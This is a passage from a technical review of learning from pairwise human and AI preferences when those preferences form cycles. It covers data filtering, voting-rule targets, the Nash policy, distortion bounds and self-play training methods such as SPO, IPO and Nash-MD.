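Curation had two stages. In the first, human annotators checked a small set of labels, using search engines for factual claims and running code when correctness depended on it. Several language models then labelled more pairs, guided by similar examples that people had checked. Over eight rounds, the researchers looked for pairs that the current reward model got wrong and collected more like them, until they had about a million pairs. The second stage used no human labels. Reward models from the first stage helped select from tens of millions of remaining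 pairs. If the best of these models confidently agreed with a pair's label, the pair stayed without further checks.

This procedure targets poor labels in general, but at least one pair from every cycle fails its confidence check, because no set of scores can support every preference in a cycle. Further judging may then change or remove a real preference.

The results were much better than those of earlier reward models. The version based on the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged 79.3% across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open reward model in the main comparison, which had 70 billion parameters. On RewardBench 2, the version based on a three-billion-parameter Llama scored 74.7%, while HRC scored 71.0% with a Llama more than twice the size.

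HRC had only about 80,000 training pairs, so this gap reflects the amount and quality of the data at least as much as the form of the model. An HRC trained on the 26 million curated pairs might do even better. But the comparison suggests that a developer with limited time would gain more from better data than from replacing Bradley–Terry. Liu and colleagues also found that several versions of the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with modified losses scored lower on average than the original Bradley–Terry version. They caution that gains on RewardBench above about 80% often don't carry over to other tests, which is another reason not to rely on GPM's early results.

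### Removing circular judgements

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) remove cycles directly from the training data. They wanted to train a small judge model on the verdicts of a larger model, Qwen2.5-Max, and suspected that circular verdicts would make the small judge less consistent.

Yu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Max compare responses from 14 language models to the AlpacaEval questions, showing it each pair in both orders. They counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed with the order. For each question, they drew an arrow from the loser to the winner of every pair, and arrows in both directions for a tie. They looked for groups of responses in which the arrows lead from any response to any other, since every cycle lies inside such a group. Within each group, they ranked the responses by number of wins and deleted the verdicts that disagreed with the ranking, which left about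 80% of the data.

This procedure would delete all three majority preferences in the three-response example. Each response has one win, so the ranking is a three-way tie, which contradicts all three preferences. Even the preference for A over B would be deleted, although nine in ten judges share it.

Fine-tuning on the filtered data lowered Yu and colleagues' measure of non-transitivity from 64.3% to 50.5%. Both figures are far higher than the cycle rates in other studies of AI judges because this measure counts responses rather than triples. Suppose a judge ranks seven responses consistently, except that the last one beats the first. Only 5 of the 35 triples are circular, but those triples link all seven responses into one group, so the measure is 100%. The measure also counts cases where one response beats another and both tie with a third.

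Greater consistency doesn't make a judge more accurate. For example, a judge that always picks the longer response would have no cycles. Agreement with people is the better test, and it improved by only 0.6 percentage points. Yu and colleagues had chosen Qwen2.5-Max using about 2,500 human-labelled comparisons. On a set of that size, an agreement rate of around two thirds has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. The filtering evidently did little harm to accuracy, but the result is weak evidence that the deleted verdicts were mistakes.

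### Telling errors from preferences

A developer can choose between these treatments most directly by collecting repeated labels on the suspect triples, from people if an AI judge produced the original labels. If the cycles disappear, the developer can safely remove them or let a reward model average them out. If all three preferences in a cycle hold up, deleting any of them discards information.

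It also helps to record who gave each label. If a cycle comes from combining groups with different rankings, a separate reward model for each group could fit the data, whereas filtering out the cycle would hide the disagreement.

An easier test is to train a Bradley–Terry model and a cyclic model on the same labels, then compare how well they predict held-out labels. In the three-response example, always predicting 0.5 gives an average loss of 0.693 per label. The best Bradley–Terry fit only lowers this to 0.662, while a model with the correct probabilities reaches 0.536. If the cycles were noise, the cyclic model would have no advantage and might do worse, because it would have fitted random labels. The test labels must be unfiltered, since filtering removes the pairs on which the two models differ most.

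A developer could test cycle filtering by comparing it with deleting the same number of equally close comparisons that belong to no cycle. If both lead to the same agreement with human judges, the benefit comes from removing close comparisons rather than cycles. If the dataset has only one pair per prompt, the developer would first have to collect labels on the missing pairs.

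## What to aim for when no response beats all others

A pairwise preference model can represent a cycle that persists after repeated labelling, such as most people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The developer still has to decide which responses the policy should give, because the cycle doesn't determine that. Voting theorists have proposed several rules for choosing, which give different answers for this three-response example.

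### Five targets

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response more than half the time. The Borda winner has the highest average win rate, so a reward model ranks it first under ideal conditions. The Copeland winner beats the largest number of other responses, regardless of the margins. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it, so it can narrow the options without identifying a single best response. The Nash policy, which may mix several responses, is one that no other policy beats more than half the time.

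| Target | Three-response example | After adding an exact paraphrase of C |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | None | None |
| Borda winner | A | C and its paraphrase |
| Copeland winner | Three-way tie | B |
| Smith set | A, B and C | All four |
| Nash policy | A 1/7, B 2/7, C 4/7 | A 1/7, B 2/7, C and its paraphrase 4/7 in total |

If there is a Condorcet winner, it is also the Copeland winner and the only member of the Smith set, and the Nash policy always outputs that response. The Borda winner may be a different response, as in the earlier example where red had the highest average win rate although most people preferred blue.

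The Nash policy never gives a response from outside the Smith set. If it sometimes did, an opponent could give only the policy's responses from inside the set, in the same proportions. This opponent would tie on average against the policy's responses from inside the set and beat those from outside, so it would win more than half the time.

The last column of the table adds a paraphrase of C that judges see as no different from C. This changes both the Borda and the Copeland winner. B becomes the Copeland winner because it now beats two responses, although it has the lowest average win rate. The Nash policy still gives either C or its paraphrase 4/7 of the time. Halpern and colleagues note that this protection covers only exact copies. For example, if judges preferred C to its paraphrase 50.1% of the time and all other preferences stayed the same, the Nash policy would never give the paraphrase,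 but it would still give C 4/7 of the time.

### The preference game

Munos and colleagues define the Nash policy through a game. Two players each choose a policy, each policy generates a response to the same prompt, and a randomly drawn judge picks the better one. A player's payoff is its chance of winning, P(π ≻ π′), which is the average of P(y ≻ y′) when y comes from π and y′ from π′. The Nash policy has the highest win rate against its own best opponent:

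π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′).

The players' chances of winning always add up to 1, so John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that the game has a solution. Since both players have the same options, neither can guarantee winning more than half the time, but the Nash policy wins at least half the time on average against any opponent.

An opponent's win rate is an average over the responses it gives, so only opponents that always give the same response need checking. In the three-response example, write a, b and c for the probabilities that the policy gives A, B and C. A beats B by 0.4 more than one half, B beats C by 0.1 and C beats A by 0.2. If the policy uses all three responses, each must win exactly half the time against it:

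A: 0.4b − 0.2c = 0,

B: 0.1c − 0.4a = 0,

C: 0.2a − 0.1b = 0.

These equations give b = 2a and c = 4a. As the probabilities add up to 1, they are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The win rates against this policy confirm the result:

A: (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.3)/7 = 0.5,

B: (1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.6)/7 = 0.5,

C: (1 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.5)/7 = 0.5.

In any cycle of three responses, the probability of each is proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets the highest probability because A has a large margin over B. An opponent would therefore gain a lot by playing A against a policy that often gave B, and C beats A.

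The Borda choice, A, is easier to beat:

| Policy | Best opponent | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | Always C | 70% |
| Always B | Always A | 90% |
| Always C | Always B | 60% |
| Each response equally often | Always A | 57% |
| Nash policy | Any of the three | 50% |

In a direct test, the Nash policy would tie with the policy that always gives A, and the difference would appear only against other opponents. The advantage of the Nash policy is that no opponent can beat it more than half the time. It also doesn't depend on how often each pair appears in the data, as long as the estimated preference probabilities are accurate.

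Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Germain Kreweras, who introduced it in 1965, and Peter Fishburn, who developed the theory of what he called maximal lotteries in 1984. Miroslav Dudík and colleagues reached the same solution in 2015, under the name "von Neumann winner", while studying learners that repeatedly choose two options and find out only which one wins. In an election, a lottery picks one outcome for everybody, whereas a language model draws a new response for each request, so different users can receive different responses from the cycle.

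### A small change in the population

In the earlier example from Munos and colleagues, the first group always prefers y₂ to y₁, the second always prefers y₁ to y₃, and the third always prefers y₃ to y₂. Each group is evenly split on the other pairs. A slight change in the groups' sizes switches the reward-maximising policy to a different response but barely changes the Nash policy.

| Share of group 1 | Share of groups 2 and 3, each | Policy that maximises reward alone | Nash policy (y₁, y₂, y₃) |
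|---|---|---|---|
| 32.3% | 33.8% | Always y₁ | 33.8%, 33.8%, 32.3% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | Any mix, because the scores are equal | 33.3% each |
| 34.3% | 32.8% | Always y₂ | 32.8%, 32.8%, 34.3% |

Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy therefore fits diverse preferences better. It is more stable here, but it doesn't represent the groups in proportion to their size. When the first group shrinks, the Nash policy gives y₃ less often, even though this group has no preference about y₃. The probabilities change because each response the policy uses must win half the time against the policy itself.

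The Nash policy also mixes responses only when there is a cycle or an exact tie. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, it always gives that response, and the other 49% never get the one they prefer.

The Nash policy can also change abruptly after a small change in preferences. Suppose B's chance of beating C in the three-response example falls from 0.501 to 0.499. Before the change, the Nash policy outputs B a third of the time and C two thirds of the time. Afterward, C beats both other responses, so the Nash policy always outputs C.

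### Answering by chance

In the three-response example, a user who asks the Nash policy the same question twice gets two different responses 57% of the time. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026) object in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* that this randomness may be undesirable where users need consistent and reliable answers.

Language models already sample their responses, so some variation is normal. It matters little if A, B and C differ only in style, but it is harder to defend if they recommend different medical treatments. A developer could sample one response for each user and prompt, and return it whenever that user repeats the prompt. Each user would then get consistent answers, and the average win rate across users would stay the same. The alternative is to give everyone C and accept that 60% of people prefer B to C.

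### Majorities and strength of preference

Win rates measure how many people prefer a response but not how strongly they prefer it. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much worse off this can leave people. They assume that each person has a utility u(y) between 0 and 1 for each response and picks y over y′ with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y′))). Here β, which is separate from the regularisation strength τ, measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. At β = 4.6, a person comparing a response of utility 1 with one of utility 0 picks the worse one 1% of the time.

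The distortion of a method is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the method's policy, for the population where this ratio is worst. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. With unlimited comparisons, the distortion of the Nash policy is at most

D(β) = (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

This equals 1.08 at β = 1, 2.34 at β = 4.6 and 5.0 at β = 10. At β = 4.6, the Nash policy therefore achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility.

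The bound is possible because people choose less consistently when they care less. In the earlier example, 60% of users find a short answer slightly more convenient and 40% cannot follow it. Suppose the difference in utility is 0.1 for the first group and 0.9 for the second. If everyone always picked the answer with higher utility, the short answer would win 60% of the time. At β = 4.6, users in the first group often choose the long answer, so the short one wins only 37% of the time and the Nash policy gives the long one.

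The proof uses two straight lines that bound the logistic curve. For utilities between 0 and 1,

P(y ≻ y′) − ½ ≤ β(L u(y) − ℓ u(y′)),

where L = ¼ is the slope of the curve at zero and ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β is its average slope between 0 and β. The inequality also holds for averages over people and responses. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility, so averaging over both policies gives

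0 ≤ L × (utility of the Nash policy) − ℓ × (highest possible utility).

The ratio of the two utilities therefore can't exceed L/ℓ, which is D(β).

No method can guarantee a lower distortion from one comparison per person. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population whose labels don't help identify the best response. In one version, 19% of people give one response a utility of 1 and all the others 0, while the remaining 81% give that response 0 and all the others 0.1. At β = 4.6, the labels for every pair split almost exactly 50:50, so no method can use them to find the best response, although its average utility is about 2.3 times that of any other.

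Reward models have weaker guarantees. Without a limit on the KL divergence, their distortion is at most D(β)², and for large β it is at least about β, twice the Nash policy's. With a limit, it can grow exponentially with β. A small example with three responses, again at β = 4.6, shows how a reward model can fail:

| | Popular response | Mild response | Niche response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 95% of people | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
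| Utility for 5% of people | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Chance of beating the popular response | – | 4.8% | 5.9% |

When the popular response makes up 97% of the samples used for comparisons, the reward model scores the niche response above the mild one. If the reference policy almost never gives the popular response and the KL limit keeps it rare, the trained policy mostly gives the niche response and loses nearly three quarters of the utility it could have had. The Nash policy gives the mild response, which beats the niche one 68% of the time.

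This failure occurs only when the comparison data differ greatly from the reference policy's own responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly reward models can perform when the reference policy generates the pairs, which is the usual assumption in theory. Their results also assume that β is the same for everyone and that all inconsistency comes from weak preferences. But judges can also be inconsistent because they are careless, whatever the strength of their preferences, and a careful judge may consistently pick an answer that is only slightly better.

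Richer data could help more than a different target. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person provide enough information about the different types of people to optimise for measures of welfare other than the average. They also say that the time a person takes to choose can indicate how strong the preference is.

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object that an average win rate can hide occasional very bad outcomes, so they use a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight. In the three-response example, A, B and C all win half the time against the Nash policy, but B wins only 10% of the time when its opponent gives A, whereas C wins at least 40% of the time whatever its opponent gives. A cautious player would therefore favour C. The paper concentrates on protecting against unfavourable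 opponents rather than protecting groups of people who strongly dislike a response, though its general framework can also apply the measure to groups of annotators.

### Staying near the reference policy

In practice, developers add KL penalties to the preference game, as they do to reward maximisation. The first player's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

This game has exactly one solution. Horwitz and colleagues describe it by an equation equivalent to

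π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ)/Z,

where P(y ≻ π) is the win rate of y against the policy itself. IPO's optimal policy has the same form, but it uses the win rate against a fixed sampling distribution.

With τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each response equally often, the solution in the three-response example gives A 28% of the time, B 20% and C 52%. A policy that always gives C would beat it 54% of the time. The solution satisfies a weaker guarantee:

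P(π′ ≻ π) ≤ ½ + τ[KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

The regularised Nash policy wins at least half the time against any policy that is at least as close to the reference policy, but it may lose more than half the time to a policy further away. Suppose one response always beats every other, but the reference policy gives it with probability one in a million. At τ = 0.1, the regularised Nash policy would give that response only about 0.015% of the time.

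The bound on distortion is limited in the same way. Gölz and colleagues prove that the regularised policy's average utility is within a factor of D(β) of that of any policy no further from the reference policy. The same argument works for other limits on distance, including one based on the chi-squared divergence. Regularisation also helps by replacing the sudden changes in the Nash policy with gradual ones.

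### Different policies for different people

If a cycle comes from combining groups with different tastes, a developer may not need to treat all users the same. Suppose half of users give one response a utility of 1 and another 0, and the other half do the reverse. Any policy that ignores these differences has an average utility of ½, while one that chooses responses based on each user's type can achieve 1.

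Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use this example and extend the Nash target to groups. Their method chooses a policy for each user based on the user's groups. A user can belong to several groups at once, and 20 groups can produce about a million combinations, too many to learn a separate policy for each. The method therefore learns one policy per group and blends the policies for the user's groups. With enough comparisons, no fixed policy beats this blend by more than a small margin on average within any group, and the distortion bound D(β) holds for each group. If nearly all members of a group have the same favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

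The researchers tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They used the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person for training. For the group that did worst, the average distortion was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with a single Nash policy. An untrained policy that served the four coffees equally often had an average distortion of 1.12. The single Nash policy raised the population's average utility but lowered it for several groups.

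The advantage depends on having groups that predict preferences. Halpern and colleagues prove that group membership can't improve the worst-case bound if it reveals nothing about preferences. In the coffee task, which had only four options, they chose the groups by judgement after looking at a reserved part of the data. They also warn that personalisation may narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

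Personalisation would remove the cycle among Condorcet's three voters, since each could receive their favourite response. But in the three-response example, if each judge's choices are fixed, at least one judge in five must have circular preferences of their own. Sorting people into groups can't remove those cycles, so the developer still needs a target for people who have them.

### Letting one player answer second

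Pásztor and colleagues avoid random answers by changing the order of play. In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, a leader commits to a response and a follower answers after seeing it. The leader expects the best possible reply and, without regularisation, solves

max_y min_y′ P(y ≻ y′).

In the three-response example, the follower's best reply to A is C, to B is A, and to C is B. Against these replies, the leader wins with probability 0.3 if it gives A, 0.1 if it gives B and 0.4 if it gives C, so it gives C. Randomising doesn't help the leader, because the follower sees the actual response before replying. Voting theorists call this way of choosing the minimax rule, which picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest.

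The leader is not guaranteed to win half the time, but it gives consistent answers, and the developer also gets a follower that can revise an answer the user rejects. With Condorcet's three equally large groups, three independent draws from the Nash policy include a given user's favourite 70% of the time. The follower moves through the cycle, so the leader's response and two revisions always include that favourite. Most of this benefit comes from not repeating answers, since a Nash policy that never repeated itself would also cover all three responses in three attempts.

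The revisions also don't lead to a final best answer. Starting from C, the follower offers B, then A, then C again. Most people prefer each response to the one before it, but the first revision replaces C with B, which has the lowest average win rate. In the researchers' experiments, the leader performed about as well as a model trained towards the Nash policy.

### More than two players

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that a game with one opponent poorly models training with varied annotators and several earlier versions of a policy. In their game, n policies each generate a response, and a policy's payoff is the probability that a judge prefers its response to all the others, minus a KL penalty. Without the penalty, a policy playing against copies of itself has a payoff of 1/n. With two players, the game reduces to the ordinary preference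 game.

Adding players can change the target even when there is a Condorcet winner. In the colour example, where three of five people rank blue first and the other two rank red first, the two-player Nash policy always gives blue. With three players, and votes split equally between identical responses, always giving blue is no longer stable. If both opponents give blue, the third player wins two fifths of the votes by giving red but only a third by giving blue. The solution is to give blue 80% of the time and red 20%. As the number of players grows, the shares approach 60% and 40%, the proportions of people who rank each colour first.

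This target gives minorities more weight than the two-player game does, but it requires data in which a judge picks the best of several responses. Pairwise preference probabilities don't generally determine how often each response would be picked. Wu and colleagues' training rule instead averages a response's pairwise win rates against the other policies. When all the policies are the same, that average equals the win rate against one of them, so the stable policy is the ordinary Nash policy. Under this rule, extra opponents can affect how training proceeds but not the symmetric solution it targets.

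## Learning a Nash policy by self-play

Solving three equations gives the Nash policy for three responses. A language model has too many possible responses for this, so training has to approach the Nash policy in steps. Most methods use self-play, which compares a model's responses with others from the same model or its earlier versions.

### The basic loop

For each prompt, the current policy writes several responses, and a judge or pairwise preference model compares them. Each response's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. If one of four responses beats two of the other three, its reward is 2/3. A training step then raises the probability of responses with high rewards, and the process repeats with the updated policy.

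In theory, each round turns the current policy π into

π_new(y) = π(y) exp(η w(y)) / Z,

where w(y) is the win rate of y against π and η is the step size. A round of IPO makes exactly this update, with η = 1/τ, if the current policy both generates the pairs and serves as the reference policy.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) build their method SPO on this loop in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Earlier methods trained two policies against each other, which is often unstable and takes more memory. Swamy and colleagues prove that one policy is enough. The preference game is symmetric, so two players who start with the same policy and follow the same rule make the same update every round.

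### Circling around the target

In the three-response example, self-play from an even split with η = 10 (a round of IPO with τ = 0.1) gives these policies:

| Round | A | B | C | Best opponent | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | Always A | 57% |
| 1 | 52% | 10% | 38% | Always C | 60% |
| 2 | 27% | 1% | 72% | Always C | 55% |
| 4 | 1% | 1% | 98% | Always B | 59% |
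| 8 | 0% | 42% | 58% | Always B | 56% |
| 10 | 0% | 84% | 16% | Always A | 80% |
| 12 | 11% | 87% | 2% | Always A | 84% |
| 13 | 85% | 15% | 0% | Always C | 65% |

The policy first favours A, then switches to C, which beats A, then to B, which beats C, and then back to A. Every policy beats the one before it more than half the time, yet the policy after round 13 loses to the policy after round 4 about 65% of the time. Beating the previous version therefore does not prove overall progress when preferences are cyclic.

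The circles also widen. The KL divergence of the Nash policy π* from the current policy rises from 0.14 at the start to 2.9 after round 13. Each round changes it by

log Σ π(y) exp(η(w(y) − ½)), summed over all responses y.

A policy's win rate against itself is ½, so w(y) − ½ averages zero over its own responses. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so the sum is at least 1 and its logarithm is never negative. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't reverse it. This argument applies whenever the Nash policy gives every response positive probability, as it does here.

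### Why the average does better

The average of the 13 policies from rounds 0 to 12 gives A 10% of the time, B 35% and C 55%. This is close to the Nash policy's 14%, 29% and 57%, and no opponent beats it more than 53% of the time.

The exponential update explains why. After T rounds, it has multiplied the starting probability of y by a factor proportional to exp(ηT w̄(y)), where w̄(y) is the win rate of y against the average policy. A response that kept beating the average policy by a clear margin would soon take up almost all the probability. It would then mostly face copies of itself and win only about half the time, so its lead over the average policy would shrink.

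Swamy and colleagues prove that the average policy approaches the Nash policy for any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average reward eventually matches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. For the exponential update with a suitable step size, the standard bound is that the best opponent's win rate against the average policy exceeds one half by at most √(ln n/(2T)), where n is the number of responses and T is the number of rounds. With three responses and η = 0.04, about 5,500 rounds guarantee an excess of at most one percentage point. The bound assumes that the learner knows every response's exact win rate in every round.

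If one policy beats every other by a clear margin, the error of the average shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T, so self-play can converge faster when there is no cycle to handle.

The average policy is awkward to use for a language model because a developer would have to store every past version and pick one at random for each request, which Rosset and colleagues call unrealistic. Averaging the networks' parameters gives a single model, but its response probabilities generally don't equal the average of the originals'. Developers usually deploy the latest policy or the one that scores best on validation data, but the guarantee for the average policy doesn't apply to either of these.

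### Cyclic preferences in control tasks

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated preferences, where they knew the true preference for every pair. In the first test, three groups each had a consistent ranking of three options, but their combined preferences were cyclic. The researchers varied the group sizes and compared SPO with a method that kept updating a reward model during training. SPO matched the Nash policy almost exactly, while the policy trained on the reward model typically ended up choosing a single option.

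The second test used a simulated four-legged robot that moves on a plane. A run lost to any run that ended within the next 45 degrees around the origin, and among runs in the same direction, the one that ended further out won. The Nash policy should therefore spread its end points evenly around the origin and far from it. During training, the robot's end point moved repeatedly around a circle with a radius of about 10. The researchers count this as success because the average over training covers the circle. But at any point in training, the robot ended its runs in roughly one direction, so an opponent that knew the direction could have beaten it by stopping slightly further round.

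These tests avoid relying on an unreliable judge because they use the same known preferences for training and evaluation. They are good evidence that self-play can find a Nash policy when there are a few options and, on average, in a simple continuous task. They don't involve language models.

Other tests in the paper did not involve cyclic preferences. When preferences came from a consistent reward, SPO needed about as many samples as the reward-model method, or fewer. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, SPO did noticeably worse on some tasks, probably because it uses raw win rates, without the averaging that lets a reward model smooth out noise. SPO had a clear advantage when the robot had to earn as much reward as possible while limiting its reward in the last quarter of a run. The competing reward model scored each step without information about earlier steps, so its failure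 there reflects that restriction rather than cyclic preferences.

SPO's practical version also takes a shortcut by comparing each new run with a stored queue of 10 to 100 earlier ones. But training a language model this way requires at least two fresh responses to every prompt, because responses to different prompts aren't comparable.

### Repeated rounds of IPO

Developers who repeat IPO in rounds have two further choices. They can keep the original reference policy or move it towards the latest policy, and they can mix on-policy pairs with pairs from a fixed source. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* studies both. In each round, the new policy is

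π_new(y) = π(y)^α π_ref(y)^(1−α) exp(w(y)/τ) / Z.

The parameter α sets how closely the reference policy follows the current policy, from staying fixed at α = 0 to always being the latest policy at α = 1. The term w(y) is the win rate of y against a mixture that gives weight λ to the current policy and 1 − λ to a fixed policy. The parameter τ is the strength of the penalty within one round.

Consider a symmetric cycle in which each of three responses beats the next with probability ½ + a. If the original reference and the fixed sampling policy both give each response equally often, an even split is the Nash policy, and a policy that starts there stays there. A policy that starts slightly off moves away and keeps oscillating if

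α² + a²λ²/(3τ²) > 1.

The left-hand side is the square of the factor by which a small deviation from the even split grows each round as it rotates around the cycle. Oscillation is more likely with more on-policy sampling, a weaker penalty, a reference that follows the current policy more closely, or a stronger cycle. At α = 1, oscillation is certain for any τ if the current policy supplies some of the samples.

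The paper also proves that every starting policy leads to the same final policy if

α + λ‖P − ½‖/(2τ) < 1.

Here P is the table of preference probabilities, and the norm ‖P − ½‖ is the most that subtracting ½ from every entry and multiplying by the result can lengthen a vector. For the symmetric cycle it equals a√3. With a = 0.2 and fully on-policy sampling, the two conditions give these thresholds:

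| α | Oscillates if τ is below | Proven to converge if τ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.115 | 0.173 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.346 |
| 0.9 | 0.265 | 1.73 |
| 1 | Any value | No value |

Taking half the samples from the fixed source halves every threshold. For values between those in the two columns, a policy that starts close to the even split returns to it, but the theorem does not guarantee this for other starting points.

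The convergence condition is conservative. Even consistent preferences can have a large norm, although the paper describes the norm as a measure of the part of the preferences that can cause cycling. If there are two responses and one wins 90% of the time, the norm is 0.4, which is higher than the 0.35 for the cycle above. The norm can also grow with the number of responses, which limits what the theorem guarantees for a language model.

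For the three-response example, with a fixed, even reference and on-policy sampling, the same kind of calculation gives an oscillation threshold of about τ = 0.12. At τ = 0.1, the regularised Nash policy gives A 28% of the time, B 20% and C 52%, but repeated IPO from an even split never settles on it. The policy moves from 52% A to 75% C, then to 54% C and 36% B, then to 42% A and 33% B, and after four rounds it nearly returns to the first of these policies.

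### Collapse onto one response

When preferences are strongly transitive, repeated rounds push the policy towards the top response instead. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that at α = 1 the policy eventually gives only that response, if each response does strictly better than the next against at least one opponent. At lower α, some variety remains, but it shrinks as α rises or τ falls.

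Suppose that X beats Y 70% of the time, that the original reference gives both equally often, and that τ = 0.1. X's win rate is 0.2 higher than Y's against any mix of the two, so the rounds converge to a policy whose log-odds of X are 0.2/(τ(1 − α)). This policy gives X 88% of the time at α = 0, 98% at α = 0.5, and all but about two times in a billion at α = 0.9. At high α, the policy changes little even if the original reference strongly favors Y. If the original reference gave X only 1% of the time, the log-odds at α = 0.9 would fall from 20 to about 15.

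The paper treats this concentration as a failure, but it is the correct result for a developer who wants the Nash policy, which always gives the response that beats every other when one exists. A developer who wants the 30% to receive their preferred response sometimes has to keep α low or choose a different objective.

### The HelpSteer simulation

The paper tested these predictions on preference tables it had built from NVIDIA's HelpSteer ratings, each covering four responses to one prompt. It used the 118 cyclic tables and the 4,924 strongly transitive ones, out of 7,497.

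The researchers ran 3,000 rounds of the IPO formula on each table. For the cyclic tables, the average size of the oscillations increased with α and with λ/τ, but it varied widely between tables. For the strongly transitive tables, variety fell almost to zero at high settings. When the researchers varied λ separately, more on-policy sampling left slightly more variety, contrary to the paper's general warning that it increases concentration. They also tested one table of each kind with each preference estimated from five simulated votes, and saw the same kinds of behaviour.

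Annotators rated each response separately and never chose between two, although the paper presents the results as evidence from real human feedback. The cycles come from comparing different pairs on different attributes, such as correctness or verbosity. The simulation applied the formula directly to the tables, without training a language model. It therefore confirms that the dynamics extend beyond the symmetric cycle, but does not show how often they occur in training.

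### Pulling the latest policy inwards

A KL penalty towards a fixed reference can stop the circling if the steps are small enough. If the rounds of fully on-policy IPO converge, they converge to the regularised Nash policy for a game with penalty strength τ_game = (1 − α)τ. Taking smaller steps with τ_game fixed requires raising both τ and α. The pull towards the solution is then proportional to the step size η and the outward drift to η², so the pull is stronger than the drift when η is small. In the three-response example with τ_game = 0.1 and η = 1, small deviations from the solution shrink by about 9% per round.

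Munos and colleagues describe online IPO as a neural-network version of this kind of self-play. It samples pairs from the current policy and takes a gradient step on the IPO loss, instead of training to the optimum in each round. These small steps avoid the oscillation that full rounds with a fixed reference can cause.

Their own method, Nash-MD, also changes the opponent. It first mixes the current policy with the reference policy,

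m(y) = π(y)^(1−ητ_game) π_ref(y)^(ητ_game) / Z,

and then improves on this mixture:

π_new(y) = m(y) exp(η P(y ≻ m)) / Z.

Regularised self-play uses the same formula but takes the win rate against π instead of m. With Nash-MD's change, Munos and colleagues prove that if D is the KL divergence of the regularised Nash policy from the current policy, then

D_new ≤ (1 − ητ_game)D + 2η².

The first term is the pull towards the target, and the second limits the drift. If the steps shrink at the right rate, D is at most 8/(τ_game²(T + 1)) after T rounds. The latest policy therefore converges, and the developer doesn't need to store earlier ones.

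For τ_game = 0.1, the bound falls below 0.01 only after about 80,000 rounds, although actual progress may be faster. Other researchers' guarantee for regularised self-play depends on the smallest probability that the reference policy assigns to any response it can produce. Nash-MD's rate does not depend on this probability, which matters for language models because most possible texts are extremely unlikely.

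The version for language models departs from the theory. It takes gradient steps instead of solving each round, and it mixes the two models' predictions one token at a time rather than mixing the probabilities of complete responses. It also lets developers choose the opponent's mixing proportion separately from the penalty.

### Nash-MD on summarisation

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a pairwise preference model with three billion parameters on about 93,000 human comparisons and used it to train the policies for 10,000 steps. An ordinary RLHF policy learned from a reward model of the same size. The pairwise model agreed with held-out human choices about 78% of the time, compared with about 76% for the reward model.

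A different and much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, then compared the trained policies with one another. The opponent during training had a large effect on the win rate against the RLHF policy:

| Share of the reference policy in the opponent | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0% (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 12.5% | 59.8% |
| 25% | 51.9% |
| 37.5% | 56.1% |
| 50% | 50.1% |
| 62.5% | 43.6% |
| 75% | 28.4% |
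| 100% (reference policy only) | 14.8% |

Each figure has a margin of error of up to 2.3 percentage points. The version with a 12.5% share performed best overall and beat plain self-play 59% of the time.

Training against the reference policy alone worked badly. Munos and colleagues suspect that the resulting policy learned to exploit the preference model's errors in comparisons with that one opponent. The reference policy may also have become too easy to beat, since every trained policy won against it at least 94% of the time. At such high win rates, good and excellent summaries score almost the same.

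They also tried an opponent whose parameters were a moving average of the policy's past parameters, to approximate the average policy with less computation. The best of these models only tied with RLHF.

This experiment is a better test than many because the pairwise model could represent cycles and a separate model, PaLM 2, did the evaluation. But Munos and colleagues didn't measure whether preferences among the summaries were cyclic. PaLM 2's comparisons of the policies do form a cycle, in which RLHF beats self-play, self-play beats one of the moving-average policies, and that policy beats RLHF. However, all three margins are about one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

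A better opponent, a more accurate preference model or different penalty settings could explain the gains even if the preferences contained no cycles. Munos and colleagues say their experiment isn't meant to show that their approach is superior, because the two approaches rely on different learned models.

### Turning the update into a loss

Several methods replace reinforcement learning with a loss that a developer can minimise in large batches. SPPO, which shares its full name, self-play preference optimisation, with SPO, follows the basic update most directly. For each sampled response, the judge estimates a win rate ŵ(y), and training minimises the average of

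[log(π_new(y)/π(y)) − η(ŵ(y) − ½)]².

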